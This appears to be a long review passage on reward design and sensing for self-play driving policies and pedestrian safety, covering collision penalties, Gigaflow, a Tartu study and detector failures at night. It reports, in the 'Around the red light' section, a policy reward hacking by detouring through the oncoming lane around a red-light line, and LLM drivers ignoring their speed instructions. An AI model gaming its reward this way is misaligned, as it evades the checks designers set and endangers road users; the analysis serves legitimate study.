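Recent work still uses flat penalties. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives −50 for any collision and +100 for reaching the goal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives −0.75 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal, and lets simulated drivers carry on after a crash. A driver that hits another road user and then reaches its goal therefore ends with +0.25, which is better than never setting off. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, collision penalties are among the most common reward terms, along with terms for speed and distance from the centre of the lane.

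Some reward functions single out people. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the penalty at −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Arriving earns +25, and leaving the road earns −15, the same as hitting a person. On these final rewards alone, setting off has a positive expected reward as long as the chance of hitting someone is below 62.5%. The separate penalty shows that the designers thought about pedestrians, but it does little for safety if it is this small relative to the reward for arriving.

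Others take severity into account. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) scales the penalty by the type of collision and the force of the impact, and adds a bonus for braking when there is a hazard. In Sisask (2026), *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, hitting another vehicle costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

so a crash at 10 metres per second costs twice as much as one at walking pace or less, give or take. The factor $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1, which means that for some simulated drivers a crash costs almost nothing.

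A year after their review, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a reward based on its recommendations. It penalises a car for entering an elliptical zone around another vehicle or an obstacle, and one version of the zone adapts to both their speeds. The reward doesn't penalise running out of time, so a car has less reason to force its way through an intersection. On average, policies trained with this reward had 21% fewer collisions than policies trained with earlier rewards. However, it penalises a crash at top speed only twice as much as the gentlest touch, and it leaves out yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks.

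*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) multiplies progress by factors for safety, comfort and keeping to the road, instead of adding the terms together. Most of these factors range from 0.1 to 1. A car that makes full progress with a safety factor of 0.1 earns 0.1, while one that makes half as much progress safely earns 0.5. A low safety factor therefore shrinks the gain from extra speed, whereas in a sum, extra speed can make up for a fixed safety penalty. The reward then subtracts further penalties for near misses, so it still sets how much progress offsets a near miss.

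### Rewards that language models write or score

Researchers have also begun to use language models to write rewards. *AED* (2025) describes a system called Eureka, in which a language model reads a simulator's source code and writes a reward as a program. Policies then train on that reward, and the model revises it based on their scores on a simple measure designed by a human. *LearningFlow* (2025) does something similar for city driving, using success rates and the values of individual reward terms as feedback.

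A language model might well include a penalty for hitting pedestrians in a reward function without being asked, because it was trained on a great deal of text by people who think hitting pedestrians is bad. The goal would still have come from people, even though no engineer specified it. If the human-designed measure used to select among generated rewards treats all collisions alike, a reward that takes severity into account gains no advantage from doing so.

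Revolve, another such system, selects among generated rewards by testing them on drives that people have annotated. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that the selected reward may be overfitted to those drives. A later version of Revolve labels its own drives after the first round, which saves human effort but could reinforce an unintended bias.

A language model can also score the driving directly. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small models rate a simulated car's actions during training and combined the ratings with an ordinary reward. They also let the models drive. On a fast highway, the policy trained only on the ordinary reward avoided collisions in 79% of drives and averaged about 26 metres per second. One of the language models, when driving, avoided collisions in 94% of drives but averaged only about 20.5, close to the lowest speed on the scale, although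 it had instructions to aim for around 30 when that was safe. Policies trained on the combined reward generally fell in between.

So the models used their own exchange rate, which was more cautious than the one in their instructions. The extra caution did not always help, and the other model avoided collisions in only 31% of drives when it had to merge. These were small models that received four numbers, the car's speed and the time to collision in each of three lanes, so the results are little evidence of how a larger model would score driving near pedestrians.

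### Distance until a human takes over

A reward can also leave out objects altogether. In the lane-following experiment by Kendall and colleagues, the reward was in effect the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Knox and colleagues list this paper as one of only four, out of 19, that clearly use no shaping.

The car learned quickly. A car that only drove straight ahead needed an intervention every 22.7 metres. After 35 training episodes and 37 minutes, the policy that learned directly from camera images averaged 143 metres between interventions. A second version, which first learned to compress the images, drove the full 250 metres without an intervention after 11 episodes and 15 minutes.

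The car learned to keep to its lane from the safety driver's interventions. If Kendall and colleagues had trained it on a street with pedestrians, the driver would presumably also have intervened whenever it headed for someone. The policy could then have learned to avoid people from the driver's judgement about when to intervene, even with no term for pedestrians in the reward function.

That judgement would also introduce distortions. An intervention counts the same whether the car was drifting onto the grass or about to hit a child, so this reward, like a flat collision penalty, doesn't reflect severity. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, and that interventions become rarer as the car improves, which leaves less to learn from. On most streets, a dangerous approach to a pedestrian would be among the rarest reasons to intervene.

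The safety driver's temperament also affects what the car learns. A nervous driver who takes over four seconds before a possible collision teaches the car to keep well away from people, while a relaxed one who waits until the last second teaches it that it can pass close to them. This difference would arise even if the reward code were identical.

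## What behaviour toward pedestrians appears without a reward for it?

A reward can penalise hitting people without specifying when to slow down, which way to swerve, or whether to stop for someone waiting at a crosswalk. A policy that copies recordings of human drivers can learn these behaviours from them. A policy trained by self-play has nobody to copy, so it will learn them by trial and error only if they help it earn the rewards it is given.

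### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy through self-play, without recordings of human driving. They used Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from Apple. The policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world is a stretched, sheared or mirrored copy of one of eight maps, with up to 150 agents that have to reach random destinations. A single network controls all the agents. For each one, it receives the size, position, heading and speed of the 20 nearest others, but not their destinations.

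The main terms of the reward are these:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −weight | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration, cornering or jolting | −weight for each | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms cover lane position, driving direction, forward movement, reversing and time. The program draws new random weights for every agent at the start of each episode. Each agent observes its own weights but not those of other agents, so a cautious driver cannot tell in advance which others are reckless. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% occasionally brake hard for no reason.

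The collision term applies to "vehicles or pedestrians", so the designers supplied the goal of avoiding both. Even an agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for hitting someone at 10 metres per second, which is as much as it gains for reaching a waypoint. The policy still had to learn how to avoid collisions while reaching its waypoints.

The simulated pedestrians are agents with a small footprint, controlled by the same network as the cars. Agents' lengths are spread evenly between 0.8 and 7 metres, so about 6% of agents, or about ten in the fullest worlds, are no longer than 1.2 metres. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a later self-play system, points out that the pedestrians follow the same bicycle-like equations of motion as the cars and get their destinations in the same way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe no link between top speed and size, and the lowest top speed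 an agent can draw is about 48 km/h. Pedestrians also lose reward for leaving the road. A Gigaflow pedestrian therefore behaves more like a tiny car than like someone who waits on the pavement and then walks across.

The pedestrian also tries to avoid the cars, because it loses reward in a collision too. That could teach cars to rely on pedestrians to get out of the way. Suppose a car loses 2.5 reward for hitting a pedestrian and 0.01 for slowing down. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the pedestrian would fail to get out of the way more than once in 250 encounters. The agents that sometimes cannot see make such failures more common, which gives the others a reason to be careful.

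Gigaflow also compensates for the rarity of dangerous moments. Training discards the steps in which the action turned out about as well as the value network had predicted, which are around 80% of all steps. A near miss is much more likely to be kept than a second on an empty road. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a version without this filtering, on a smaller budget, it levelled off at a lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

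### Manoeuvres that nobody scripted

One test blocked several lanes of a highway so that all the traffic had to merge into the remaining one. After 100 million steps of training, the agents drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions and sometimes changed lanes, but they couldn't merge across several lanes. They learned to do this at around 5 billion steps, and by 100 billion every agent got through without an incident. The reward had no term for merging, but merging let agents reach their destinations instead of avoiding collisions by sitting behind the obstruction forever.

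The team also tested whether the policy changes its manoeuvre when another driver does something unexpected, by scripting a nearby vehicle to hold a constant speed in one run and do something else in another. When the vehicle cut into the policy's lane, the policy changed lanes. When the vehicle stopped in the road, the policy drove round it. The policy also chose another route when an obstruction was placed 156 metres ahead, and changing only the dimensions of its own car led it to make a three-point turn instead of a U-turn.

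The policy in the earlier icy-road example had only one way to avoid a collision and failed when that stopped working. Gigaflow's policy switches between several, which is much better evidence of a goal. The network has no separate planning module, so it may have practised enough variations to have a ready response for each. But that makes little difference for predicting what the car will do, as long as the responses carry over to new situations. These tests used vehicles and obstructions, and it would be worth repeating them with a person who stops halfway across the road.

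### A map of danger

To see what the value network had learned, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated car at every position on a stretch of road and recorded the network's estimate for each one. In one case, another vehicle was moving along the road at 36 km/h. When the car was standing still, the estimates were low in front of that vehicle, where it was about to hit the car. As the car's speed increased, the low estimates moved behind the other vehicle, where the car would run into it. The network also gave lower estimates to cars that took a sharp corner too fast.

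The value network learned to value these positions from the rewards that followed, including the collision penalties, without anyone marking the positions as dangerous. It therefore ranks situations that lead to a crash below others, but it ranks them by expected reward, which a bad route or a long delay also lowers.

The policy may not contain the same map. In Gigaflow, the policy and the value network share no weights. The value network affects training, but the finished policy can drive without it. When the team removed other road users from a scene one at a time, some removals changed only the value estimate. For example, a speeding car approaching a queue at a red light makes the situation worse for everyone in the queue, but a driver there may be unable to do anything about it. Showing that the policy itself represents danger would require probing the policy or intervening on it.

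### 17.5 years between incidents

In a long test at the end of training, agents averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or leaving the road). For reference, the team cites about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States.

That comparison makes the policy look better than it should. The test had 50 agents, all running the same network with the collision weight set to its maximum of 3. The team had removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and the random traffic lights, and had added a safety margin by making vehicles appear slightly larger in the observations. The simulated vehicles were between 2 and 5.5 metres long, so none was the size of a pedestrian. The 17.5-year figure measures how well careful copies of one policy avoid each other, so it is not evidence of how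 the policy drives around people.

Other benchmarks did include pedestrians. On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The team attributes four of them to pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them. On Waymax, another simulator based on recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. In about 42% of those collisions, the car was already touching something, typically a pedestrian, when the scenario began. The team judged only five of the 187 to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Even allowing for the team judging its own policy, this is a very good record for a network that trained with tiny cars in place of people.

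There is less reason to think that Gigaflow learned to behave like a pedestrian. In a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, its policy controlled the vehicles and bicycles, but a simple rule moved the pedestrians straight ahead unless a collision was less than half a second away.

### Crosswalks in Tartu

Sisask and two colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia set out to build a similar system that could eventually drive in their city. They trained on a map with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 agents at a time in an area 200 metres square. Their pedestrians cross the road at crosswalks and elsewhere, but follow fixed paths and never react to the cars. This removes one problem with Gigaflow's training, because a car cannot learn to rely on these pedestrians to get out of the way.

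The reward has no term for yielding to anyone. After the equivalent of 57 years of driving, the team tested a policy on 64 scenes in which a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. It stopped to let the person cross in 39% of them. They then ran the same scenes with the pedestrian walking across:

| What the policy did | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian | 71% |
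| Drove over the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

The team counts the first two rows as yielding, which gives 85%. That figure may overstate how considerate the policy is. Passing behind a moving pedestrian avoids a collision and loses less time than stopping, so a policy that only minimised collisions and delay would be expected to do it. Passing behind is safe in training because the simulated pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, but real people sometimes do, especially when a car is heading for the spot they have just left.

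Some of the 71% may also be luck, because a car that ignored the pedestrian would sometimes pass behind them anyway. Repeating the scenes with the pedestrian hidden from the policy would show how often this happens.

Stopping for someone who is still at the roadside is harder to explain, because nothing is in the way. Pedestrians in this simulator are there to cross the road, so a person at the roadside may be a sign that a collision is more likely. A policy could learn to be careful around pedestrians without learning that they should go first. Its behaviour would then depend on how soon a collision seems likely rather than on whether the person has priority, which could help explain why it stops in some scenes and not in others.

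### Did hitting a pedestrian cost anything?

These results would be less impressive if the simulator penalised hitting pedestrians. The collision penalty that Sisask lists is for hitting "another vehicle", and it is unclear whether it also applied to pedestrians.

The Tartu team modified PufferDrive, a simulator from Emerge Lab, a research group at New York University. Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide* describes the default penalty as one for hitting "another actor", and the lab's manual, *PufferDrive*, includes pedestrians and cyclists among the objects in a scene. This suggests that hitting a pedestrian was penalised. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both documents also call the event a vehicle collision, and the team added its own pedestrians to its modified version.

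If the penalty covered pedestrians, then avoiding them was a rewarded goal, and the policy learned only how to achieve it, as in Gigaflow. Passing behind people would then be a learned way to avoid hitting them, as merging is a learned way to get around a blocked lane.

If the penalty did not cover pedestrians, it would be remarkable that the policy learned to avoid most of them over 57 simulated years among them. The network would have acquired a goal that its designers left out. The best explanation would be that its tendency to avoid vehicles had carried over to pedestrians. The observation doesn't include the type of object, and the smallest vehicles in training are the size of a bicycle, so a pedestrian might look enough like a vehicle for the policy to avoid it.

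But that tendency would probably not last. Size and speed are enough to tell most pedestrians from cars, and each time the policy saved a second by driving through a pedestrian, training would make it slightly more likely to do so again. The results for vehicles suggest that avoidance depends closely on the penalty. The weight on the collision penalty ranged evenly from 0 to 1 across drivers. Pairs of drivers who both had weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. At least one driver had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected by chance. A policy with no penalty for hitting pedestrians should therefore hit many of them.

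In three sets of test routes in the CARLA simulator, the policy hit one pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of it. The team also proposes a new penalty for driving past people who are waiting to cross, and it would be odd to propose that first if hitting them still carried no penalty. So training probably already penalised hitting pedestrians, though training a second policy with that collision penalty explicitly switched off would settle the question.

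### Who goes first?

The clearest result from Tartu concerns other cars. The team set up 63 scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and another on a side road were heading for the same junction or roundabout and would collide if both kept their speed. The side road always had a stop line. Most of these lines stand for yield signs in Tartu, so the vehicle on the side road should give way. There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road wrongly gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, which vehicle went first changed in only one scene.

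The policy had learned that one car must wait, but not that the stop line determines which one. It could not have learned this from the reward, as a small example shows. Suppose two cars arrive together. If both go, they crash and each loses 1. If either car goes while the other waits, the first earns 0.25 and the second earns 0.24 because of the delay. If both wait, neither earns anything.

| | Side road goes | Side road waits |
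|---|---|---|
| **Main road goes** | −1, −1 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| **Main road waits** | 0.24, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

(The main-road car's reward comes first.) When one car goes and the other waits, neither can get more reward by changing only its own action. This is true whichever car goes first, and the total reward is the same. Two copies of a policy can therefore settle on any shared rule, such as letting the faster car go first, without losing reward for ignoring the sign.

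Giving way to the main road is a convention. It works because other drivers follow it too, and the opposite rule would work equally well if everyone followed that. Braking for a car that is already in the way, however, prevents a crash whatever rule the other driver follows. We can expect self-play with a collision penalty to produce this second kind of behaviour, but we have no particular reason to expect it to produce the conventions that people happen to use.

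The policy's behaviour at stop signs in CARLA shows the same difference. The team watched 117 recordings of it breaking the stop-sign rule. In 62% of them, it had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So the policy usually stopped when stopping was useful, and it had no reason to stop at a sign when the intersection was empty.

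In one apparent exception, the designers probably supplied the convention through a map. Cars that started in the wrong lane for a turn moved to the correct lane first in 127 of 128 scenes, although the reward has no term for turning lanes. The waypoints come from that map, which connects lanes only where a turn is legal, so they probably led the cars into the correct lane.

Much of what people expect from cars at crosswalks is convention too. Either the car or a person waiting at the kerb could go first, and nobody gets hurt as long as both expect the same thing. In Gigaflow, where small agents also avoid collisions, traffic could run smoothly with pedestrians always waiting for cars. A policy that learned this convention would rarely collide with pedestrians in self-play but would be dangerous near a school.

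### Around the red light

The Tartu study does have a reward term for traffic lights, but the policy learned to run some red lights without a penalty. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and a car loses reward if it crosses that line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane and drove around the line into the intersection.

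This is reward hacking, which means earning reward or escaping a penalty in a way the designer did not intend. The team looked at 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimates that about 16% were reward hacking. Nearly all of the others resulted from a difference between the two simulators. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red after a car has passed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection, and the training simulator does not.

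The listed rewards help to explain the detour. In the tests, the penalty weight for running a red light was 1. The penalty for driving against the direction of the lane was up to 0.25 per second, assuming that the simulator compared the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane. Two seconds on the wrong side would then add up to at most half the penalty for running the light. Waiting might have been better still, but all the simulated drivers share one network, and during training half of them had a much smaller weight for driving in the right direction. Their penalty for the detour was at most 0.025 per second, so the habit may have started with them.

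Waiting also reduces an agent's total reward, because later rewards count for less. Gigaflow multiplies rewards by 0.999 for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so a one-minute wait reduces a reward of 1 to 0.82. If that were the only reward at stake, an agent with a red-light weight below 0.18 would do better to run the light. For a ten-second wait, the threshold is only about 0.03. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training. They found that the policy still waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks, so it had learned something more general than waiting for ten seconds.

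Gigaflow had hardly any red-light violations in CARLA, even though its reward treats red lights in much the same way. Sisask notes this difference but cannot explain it. A loophole in the reward makes hacking possible, but whether a policy finds the loophole also depends on the network, the maps and the rest of training.

Like merging, the detour around the line is useful because it serves rewarded ends, but the designers wanted only the merging. The team suggests closing the loophole by also penalising cars for driving through the intersection while the light is red. Failure to yield at a stop line is harder to penalise, because the team has not found a general method for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest adding human data for behaviour like that.

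### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (June 2026) tested how much human data self-play needs. They used a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They warn that a policy trained only on a reward like this might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because the reward doesn't rule out either.

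They first trained a small network to copy recorded driving. They then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play, with an added penalty for choosing actions that the copying network considered unlikely:

$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \tau(a)\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability the copying network gives action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the new policy gives it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the copying network brakes with probability 0.8. If the policy brakes with probability 0.5, the sum is about 0.19, and if it brakes with probability 0.1, the sum is about 1.36. Training calculates the sum in the situations the policy gets into, so unlike ordinary behaviour cloning, it isn't limited to the situations in the recordings.

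In the main test, the policy controlled one car while all other road users followed their recorded movements. The table shows results for 10,000 new scenes, including results for SMART, the imitation model from the probing study, after it was trained further in simulation.

| Training | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
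| Self-play and 10 minutes of human data | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART, 52 days of human data | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recordings, about 200 nine-second scenes, reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. Per thousand scenes, the policy had 14 fewer at-fault collisions but went off the road 8 more times, so the overall improvement was smaller than two thirds. Even self-play alone used some information from people here, because the vehicles' starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic.

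The policy probably improved because it learned some human conventions from the recordings. In one scene, the policy trained by self-play alone squeezed through a narrow gap between other vehicles, while the one also trained on human data waited for them to pass. Squeezing through can be safe when the other cars are copies of the same policy and leave enough room, but a human driver might not. But human data also reduced collisions from 1.0% to 0.2% when all the cars were copies of the same policy. Copies already share whatever conventions they have learned, so part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps more careful driving in general.

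The test also can't show whether people would have adjusted to the policy, because replayed road users don't brake or step back. This puts a policy that relies on their cooperation at a disadvantage. That is arguably the right standard for pedestrians, since a car should not depend on people jumping out of its way. But the table combines all road users, so it does not show whether the human data made the policy better at avoiding pedestrians or more likely to stop for them.

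These results also show that a convention can become useful without a reward of its own. Once most other drivers give way at stop lines, a car that ignores the lines will crash more often, and an ordinary collision penalty is enough to teach it the rule. The same could work at crosswalks if simulated pedestrians stepped out expecting cars to stop. *SHRED* comes closer to this setup by training pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles together, with different movements, rewards and destinations for each. The designers then have to choose the simulated pedestrians' goals, and that choice will affect whether the cars learn to stop for them.

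## How do the sensor inputs limit what can be learned?

A reward can penalise every collision with a pedestrian, but the policy can respond only to what it observes. If two situations produce the same observations from beginning to end, the policy will brake with the same probability in both, whatever reward or data it was trained on.

Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) make this part of the definition of a strategy in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model for making decisions with incomplete information. Perceptual aliasing occurs when different parts of an environment look similar to the sensors but require different actions. *Perseus* (2011) explains the term while describing an algorithm for POMDPs.

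Information theory gives a more general version of the limit. Let $K$ be the kind of object ahead, $O$ everything the policy has observed so far, and $A$ its action. The kind of object can affect the action only through the observations, so

$$I(K;A) \le I(K;O)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. In words, the car's actions cannot carry more information about what the object is than its observations do.

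Suppose half of the objects are people and half are boxes, and a sensor identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time. Its reports carry 0.53 bits of information about which kind an object is. A policy that braked for 99% of people and drove through 99% of boxes would need 0.92 bits, so no network could learn it from this sensor. Training can teach a network what people usually look like, but it can't supply information about a particular object that is missing from the sensor's report.

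### A person and a cardboard box

At night, a crouching person and a cardboard box might produce the same dark patch in the camera image until it is too late to stop. Suppose the penalty is 1 for braking, 1,000 for hitting a person and 0 for hitting a box. If a share $p$ of these patches are people, the average penalty for driving on is $1{,}000p$, so braking is better whenever $p$ is above 0.1%.

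If 1% of the patches are people, driving on brings an average penalty of 10, and the best policy is to brake for every patch. If only 0.05% are people, the average penalty falls to 0.5, and the best policy is to drive through them all, including the people. The penalty for hitting a person is the same in both cases, although a passenger would probably think the first policy cares greatly about people and the second not at all. Only the base rate differs, and designers influence that when they choose the training data. A frozen policy also doesn't adjust to a new base rate, so if it learned to drive through the patches when 0.05% were people, it will still do so on a street where 1% are.

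With the sensor that is right 90% of the time and a base rate of 0.05%, the best policy brakes when the sensor reports a person and drives on when it reports a box, so it hits 10% of the people. At a base rate of 1%, about 0.11% of the objects reported as boxes are still people. That is just above the threshold, so the best policy brakes for everything and the sensor makes no difference.

Copying a driver can work much worse than learning from the reward. Suppose the driver sees more detail than the camera and brakes only for the people, who make up 1% of the patches. In the recordings, the patches all look identical and the driver brakes at 1% of them. The policy minimises the logarithmic loss by braking with probability 0.01 at every patch, so it hits 99% of the people. Its average penalty per patch is 9.91, compared with 1 for always braking. The driver had the right goal and the policy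 copied the driver as well as it could, but it lacked the information that made the driver's behaviour safe.

### A ceiling on the reward

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate how much reward a sensor allows, however large the network and however it was trained. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, one version of their result is

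$$R\ln\frac{R}{R_0} + (1-R)\ln\frac{1-R}{1-R_0} \le I(S;O)$$

Here $R$ is the highest average reward that any policy can earn with the sensor, $R_0$ is the highest that any policy can earn without it, and $I(S;O)$ is the information the sensor gives about the true state $S$. If a robot can avoid collisions half the time without a sensor, and the sensor supplies 0.14 bits (0.1 nats), then no policy can avoid them more than about 72% of the time.

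In one of the team's tests, a simulated robot chose among ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders, using a sensor that measured distance along a set of rays. With five rays, no policy could avoid collisions more than 79% of the time. A trained network with 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time, so a five-ray robot could not have matched it, however well it was trained.

Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute between Tesla, which favours cameras alone, and Waymo, which uses several kinds of sensor. Their method is the right kind of tool for settling it, but they apply it only to much simpler problems. A car's cameras produce far more complicated data, and the limit that cameras impose also depends on how often cars meet situations that cameras cannot resolve.

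### Object lists, cameras and laser scanners

A policy that receives a list of objects doesn't have to discover what a person is, because a designer has already decided what counts as an object. It only has to learn how to respond to the objects listed. But training can't restore information that the list leaves out. The policies that Jeon and colleagues probed received no pedestrians at all, so they could learn about a person only indirectly, for example from another car stopping at a crosswalk. The Tartu policy's observations didn't include object types, and they omitted light poles entirely.

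Even a well-designed list depends on the detector that fills it in. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) looked at frames from three driving datasets in which some object required the car to brake. The detector's first list included that object in 84.8% of the frames from nuScenes, 90.2% from Argoverse 2 and 70.4% from Argoverse-HD. The paper's method searches the image again in the places where an object, if present, would change the car's plan. This raised the figures to 92.3%, 96.5% and 96.3%, so the images often contained enough information to find objects missing from the first list. But of the pedestrians and cyclists missing from that list, the second search found only 24% to 45%.

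Lists can also leave out what a person is about to do. Dariu Gavrila, who leads a research group on intelligent vehicles at Delft University of Technology, told Communications of the ACM that earlier self-driving vehicles treated pedestrians only as "moving dots". In 2019 his group demonstrated a car that judged from pedestrians' posture whether they had noticed it, and steered around those who hadn't. The car could not have made that judgment from position and speed alone. Gavrila cautioned that the group had solved the problem only for one clearly visible pedestrian.

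Camera images keep details such as posture, clothing, wheelchairs and a ball rolling out from behind a van. The network must learn which patterns of pixels are people and infer how far away they are, because a single image doesn't record distance directly. Images give the network much more room to form its own categories, but pedestrians matter in so few frames that it might not learn good ones.

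Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works without street lighting. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. These sensors can distinguish situations that look identical to a camera. A life-size cardboard photograph of a person might look real in a camera image taken from straight ahead, but lidar would measure a flat surface. The network still has to learn which measurements matter. Extra sensors don't guarantee better driving on a given test, as Zhu and colleagues' camera-only planner showed on NAVSIM.

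### People who are out of view

Once a pedestrian has walked behind a parked van, the current image may be the same as if nobody were there. The earlier images differ, though, and a policy with memory can use them. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) argues that an agent needs stored observations, actions or rewards to avoid perceptual aliasing.

An example from Konsta and colleagues shows how much memory can help when sensors leave out something the robot needs to know. A robot starts one or two steps to the left or right of a goal. It observes its distance from the goal but not which side it is on, and each attempt to move succeeds half the time. If it knew the side, it would need an average of 2 attempts from the near positions and 4 from the far ones, or 3 overall (the paper prints 4). Without memory, any fixed rule sends the robot the wrong way forever from one side, and choosing directions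 at random takes 10 attempts on average. With memory, the average is about 4.74, because once a move changes its distance, the robot can tell which side it is on.

*BeyondSight* (2026) applies the idea to a network that drives from sensor data. The network keeps a hypothesis about each road user who disappears from view and updates it over time. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second goes behind a five-metre van, such a system can predict that she will emerge at the other end after about 3.6 seconds. If she stops behind the van, the prediction will be wrong. According to the paper, hypotheses can become outdated when a road user stays hidden for a long time, and the test data may not capture sudden stops or turns.

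Video prediction can train this kind of memory without labels. If a network loses track of the pedestrian behind the van, her reappearance increases its prediction error, so gradient descent favours keeping information about her. This works only if the network's memory and the training clips are long enough to cover her disappearance and return.

Neither method reveals a child who was already behind the van when the car arrived. The car might detect feet under the van, but otherwise it can only use the base rate of people behind parked vans. The features Löwens and colleagues stored from earlier drives provide the same sort of information. A policy can still learn to slow down beside parked vans, just as the best policy in the box example brakes for every patch when enough of them are people.

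*CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated a European safety test in which a child runs out from behind an obstruction. The car detected the pedestrian only 13.97% of the time and avoided a collision in 65.63% of runs. When it also received data from a sensor at either of two well-chosen roadside positions, it avoided every collision, which shows that the earlier collisions happened because the car lacked information, not because it was unable to brake.

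### Pedestrians in the dark

Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark, according to Kidd and Spivey (2025) in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They tested emergency braking in three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. These systems only brake, but they need the same information about pedestrians as a driving policy does.

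Each SUV drove at 40 km/h at night toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, with the mannequin's clothing and the street lighting varied between trials. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. With no street lighting and the mannequin in black, the Honda didn't slow down on low beams, but it reduced its speed by 40% on high beams. The software was the same, so the extra light must have supplied information that the system could use.

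More reflected light did not always make the cars slow down. One outfit had reflective strips at the joints, which make it easier for human drivers to recognise a moving body. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed down for this outfit, although both had slowed for plain black clothing in some conditions. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate pieces rather than a human form. If so, the systems had learned a category of "person" too narrow to include someone wearing reflective strips, much like a category that leaves out wheelchair users.

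All three SUVs had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two that usually hit the mannequin had radar. The Subaru's record shows that a car's sensors can provide enough information to stop in these conditions. The others may have had worse sensors or made worse use of them, and the tests don't show which. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had detected her seconds before the impact, so missing sensor information doesn't explain every failure to stop.

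Cars have become better at avoiding pedestrians at night. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that four cars avoided a crossing mannequin in 60% of night tests, compared with 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. The effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

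Darkness also reduces the number of examples available for learning. *NightSteps* (2026) notes that one standard dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross has 3 night clips out of 347, and another has none. General driving datasets have a larger share of night recordings, which *WTEFNet* (2025) puts at about 20% for BDD100K and 17% for nuScenes. Engineers can fix a shortage of night recordings by collecting more, but more recordings won't help if the camera records only black pixels where the pedestrian is.

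### Children, skin tone and hidden legs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, if at all. The table shows the share that the detectors missed, on average:

| Pedestrians | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
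| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
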